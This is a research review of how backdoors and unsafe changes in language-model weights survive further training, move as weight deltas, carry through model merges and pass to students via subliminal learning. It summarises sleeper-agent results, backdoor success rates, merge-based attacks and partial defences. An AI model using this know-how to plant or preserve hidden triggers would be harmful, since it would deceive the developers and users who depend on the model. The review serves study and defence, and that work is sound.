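Developers often start from weights that another organisation trained. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). If the original weights contain an unwanted change, it may carry over when the new developer trains the model further, merges it with other models, or trains a different model on its outputs.

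Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Ordinary tests don't reveal the behaviour because they don't include the trigger, and ordinary training data has no examples of good behaviour when the trigger is present.

### Backdoors under further training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then tried supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. None of these reliably removed the backdoor, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial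 training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on prompts that nearly matched it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this gives a false impression of safety.

The backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Hubinger and colleagues inserted the behaviour deliberately, so we can't infer from their results how many released models contain anything similar.

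Later studies found that ordinary training removes much more. Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents (models that read files and run commands) with a backdoor that makes them leak credentials when triggered. They trained each model on harmless coding tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
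|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 tests, so the one-point changes in the last column aren't meaningful. In a second test with the trigger placed earlier, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that could also be chance. Reinforcement learning ran for only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning, so we can't conclude that it is the gentler method. The results also don't show the effect of size that Hubinger and colleagues found, but they are a poor test of it because the 30B model belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

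A rate of 7% is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. Reported success rates therefore depend on how many attempts a study allows. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) counts a success if any of 32 attempts works. After a full round of clean training, one backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 92.7% of cases and another in 3.2%. A rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure, so it is not directly comparable to the much lower rates in the table.

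Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 clean examples brought a backdoor's success rate close to zero. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, further clean pre-training reduced a backdoor's success rate roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If such a backdoor loses ten percentage points between steps 100 and 200, it loses another ten by step 400 and another ten by step 800. Backdoors that all worked almost every time at first declined at different rates. One fell faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so neither the initial success rate nor the early decline predicted how much would survive.

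Examples that oppose the hidden behaviour work much faster. Souly and colleagues had taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after the trigger. Training on about 100 German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger, cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor learned in fine-tuning. A few hundred opposing examples also largely undid the refusal edits. But a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples that oppose it.

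A developer can try to get around this by installing a second, known backdoor and then training it away, in the hope that the unknown one goes too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this in 115 experiments on Qwen3 8B. Installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In 19% of cases the old trigger set off the new behaviour, in 10% the original partly survived, and in 15% it persisted. (The paper prints the last three figures without percent signs. They are treated as percentages here because counts out of 115 would leave 62% erased, not 56%.) Training away the second backdoor then brought the original below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

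Even so, a model can stop acting on a trigger but still recognise it. When Huang and colleagues trained models to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the harmful action, the models stopped taking the action but still recognised the trigger every time. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that had returned to normal behaviour. Fine-tuned chat models keep recognising harmful requests in much the same way after they stop refusing them.

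### Backdoors as weight deltas

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate a backdoor by training two models on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without, and subtracting:

$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tuned model, instead of the base model's, cancels what both fine-tuned models learned about the task, but the result still includes random differences between the two training runs. The experiments all use image models, mostly versions of CLIP.

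Adding a backdoor vector to a clean model gives it the backdoor. Scaling up the vector makes the backdoor succeed much more often, while accuracy on normal images hardly changes. Adding a second backdoor vector can strengthen the first. This works well when the two backdoors share a task and target and differ only in details, but less well when the task or target differs. Vectors from a simple type of backdoor also strengthened a more sophisticated type, but vectors from the sophisticated type did not strengthen the simple one.

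Merging with clean models weakens a backdoor. If someone combines the deltas of ten models at a strength of 0.1 each, and one model has a backdoor, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{clean merge}} + 0.1\,\text{BV}$$

so only a tenth of the vector remains. After such a merge, the simple backdoors worked on fewer than 0.3% of images with the trigger. The sophisticated ones worked on 27% of images in one dataset and 84% in the other. However, those exploit weaknesses that the pre-trained model already had, and Pawlak and colleagues found that they work even when every model in the merge is clean. Part of the 84% is therefore not inherited from the tampered model at all.

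As a defence, Pawlak and colleagues subtract the vector of a simple backdoor that the defender made without knowing anything about the attacker's backdoor. This lowered one rate from 27% to 17–21% and the other from 84% to 65–67%, and reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Against the strongest attack in the paper, the rates fell only from 97.2% to 89.2% and from 99.99% to 99.83%. The researchers call the defence effective, but by these results it is partial at best.

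Subtraction removes so little because the simple and sophisticated vectors are only partly aligned. Their cosine similarity was 0.503 on the first dataset and 0.665 on the second. Subtracting the best possible multiple of one vector from the other leaves a share $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$ of the other's length, or 86% on the first dataset and 75% on the second.

The true overlap may be even smaller. If three changes $b$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are unrelated and equal in length, the differences $b - c_1$ and $b - c_2$ still have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain $b$. Pawlak and colleagues compute some of their vectors from a shared model. If they did so here, a similarity of 0.5 would be no evidence that the two backdoors have anything in common.

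Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, remove backdoors from language models more selectively. They train many pairs of clean and backdoored models from one base, and average or otherwise combine the resulting vectors into prototypes. For a suspect model, they choose the prototype most similar to its weight delta. They then find the layer above which the similarity rises, split the delta of each matrix in the later layers into components, and shrink the ones that line up with the prototype. Across six kinds of attack, the method reduced attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, and in some cases to 1.6%, with less than a 3% loss in ordinary performance.

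This result is much better than plain subtraction's, although the two methods were tested against different attacks on different kinds of model. The result depends on the unknown backdoor resembling the simulated ones. The attack still works several percent of the time, so an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly. A developer who fine-tunes the purified model should test it again.

Defences applied before release have done worse. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues found that four methods meant to make weights resist harmful fine-tuning often failed when the attacker's training differed from the training the defender had simulated.

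### Merging an unsafe model with safe ones

A model can make a merged model unsafe even if it has no backdoor. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that popular merging methods pass on a model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. They propose generating safety examples and examples from each model's field, then using both to work out how to merge the models.

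How much one harmful model affects a merged model depends on the merging rule. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when one component of its weights is above 1. This component is 2 in the shared chat model and in four fine-tuned versions of it, but 0 in a fifth version that has lost its refusals. Averaging the five versions gives 1.6, so the merged model still refuses. Adding all five deltas (each version's difference from the chat model) to the chat model at full strength gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the merged model complies.

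More complicated merging rules are not reliably safer. In the experiments by Kozodoi and colleagues, the TIES rule preserved many more refusals than plain averaging. But *SafeMERGE* (2025), which restores safety by merging selected layers, found that TIES improved safety in one case and hurt performance in the others, sometimes making the model more harmful.

Testing each model before a merge doesn't solve the problem either. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its parts had. An attacker can cause this deliberately. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that look safe individually, but merging them raises the rate of harmful answers from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%.

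Safety can also decline when every model in the merge is legitimate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-tuned models with their own base models, which amounts to applying only part of the chat delta. Scores on a test of toxic text moved towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed flat. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can download. The merge may therefore give an attacker nothing new, but anyone who deploys the merged model expecting it to refuse like the chat model still needs to test it.

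### Traits passed on through a model's outputs

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait without anyone copying its weights. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. In one example, they told a teacher model to love cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything else. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction, but it became more likely to say a cat when asked for its favourite animal.

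Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with Qwen2.5 7B and several animals. With wolves, the share of answers that mentioned one rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best LoRA rank. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that backdoors can also pass between models this way. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can pass even when the student doesn't train on the teacher's text, through the scores that a judge model gives to the student's own answers.

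*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simpler version that uses a classifier of handwritten digits. The teacher has some extra outputs that play no part in its training on digits. The student starts from the same weights and is trained only to reproduce those extra outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits even though its training includes no digits or labels.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights have since changed only a little, one small step of training the student on the teacher's outputs, whatever the inputs, can't move the student away from the teacher and generally moves it closer.

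The reasoning is short. Let $\delta$ be the teacher's weight delta, and let $J$ describe how much the output on some input changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

$$\Delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

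For example, let $J = (1, 2)$, $\delta = (0.3, -0.1)$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The teacher's and student's outputs differ by 0.1, and the student moves by (0.05, 0.1). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap between the student's update and the teacher's delta is 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.005, which is positive.

The theorem covers only a single step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that later steps may stop following the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the overlap throughout training in the digit experiment and showed that it stayed weakly positive and helped cause the transfer. A method meant to prevent the transfer reduced the overlap but didn't stop the student from acquiring the trait.

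### Why the starting point matters

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did. The student's outputs then change with its weights according to a different $J$, and they differ from the teacher's in many ways unrelated to the trait, so the overlap could be negative. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights.

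This fits the basin account, even though nobody adds a delta to the student. The student rebuilds part of the teacher's delta from the delta's effects on the teacher's outputs, which works best when the two models respond to weight changes in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes what the student rebuilds as roughly a single direction in the student's activations, close to the direction that the teacher's instruction adds.

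Reordering the teacher's hidden units would make its delta useless to the student but leave its outputs unchanged, so the student would learn from them exactly as before. The result of training on outputs, unlike that of adding a delta directly, can therefore depend only on how the two models behave and respond to training.

A shared start helps but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment on small models whose pre-training differed in known ways. The table shows the share of student runs that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain among those runs in the probability of naming the animal.

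| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out unsuccessful runs, so the typical gain between different models is even smaller. The basin account predicts the drop from 35.3 to 6.0, because Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers even between models trained separately from the same random weights. The account doesn't explain why sharing those random weights still helped. In OLMo models, sharing them seemed to help less. Pairs with different initial weights but the same training text gained 3.4 points, while pairs with the same initial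 weights but different text gained 2.1.

Tang and colleagues also trained students to match the teacher's full set of token probabilities, as companies often do when they train a small model from a larger one. With this method, transfer was about as strong between different models as between pairs of the same model. But the full set includes the probabilities of animal names. When students learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal left almost no transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore be ordinary learning from the animal-name probabilities, which a filter on the text would miss.

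The effect is also fragile. The Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the default system prompt used in training. They found no transfer with full fine-tuning and conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, but this is too strong, because Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. A developer who trains a model on another model's outputs should still check whether the two share a base, and test the student with the system prompt used in its training.

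### Whether harmful changes carry further than safe ones

The measurements don't support a general rule that harmful changes last and safe ones don't. Ordinary fine-tuning removed 80% to 93% of a backdoor's effect in tests by Zhan and colleagues, while harmless LoRA fine-tuning removed at most about 59% of Llama 3.1's refusals in experiments by Cao and colleagues.

A backdoor counts as having survived even if it works only 7% of the time, because an attacker needs just one success. But safety training counts as lost if the model refuses only 7% of harmful requests, since a defender needs it to refuse nearly all of them.

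Harmful changes probably seem more durable partly because researchers have worked harder to make them last. Researchers who study attacks look for the changes that last longest, and Zhan and colleagues found that deliberate preparation makes a backdoor much more durable. Fewer people have tried as hard to make safety training durable. In the closest comparison, Nutter and colleagues moved two changes to chat models. One that taught good values worked at normal strength, while one that taught bad medical advice had to be applied at triple strength. The models and tests were different, so this doesn't show that good changes transfer better, but it is hardly evidence that harmful ones do.

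For transfer between versions of a model, much of the concern about harmful deltas is extrapolation:

| Change | Added to or merged with a model from the same base | Added to a different release or pre-training checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, languages, maths | measured | measured, with mixed results |
| Restored or strengthened refusals | measured | measured only as part of whole chat deltas |
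| Lost refusals | measured in merges | apparently untested |
| Backdoors | measured, mainly in image models | apparently untested |

Instruction tuning transferred well between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, so a harmful delta might too. But in OLMo 2, a maths delta could work on one checkpoint and fail on another 6,000 steps later, and a backdoor may depend on more precise details than instruction-following does. Researchers could safely test whether backdoors transfer with a harmless one, such as the switch to German that Souly and colleagues used. They would add its delta to the model's next release and count how often the trigger still works.
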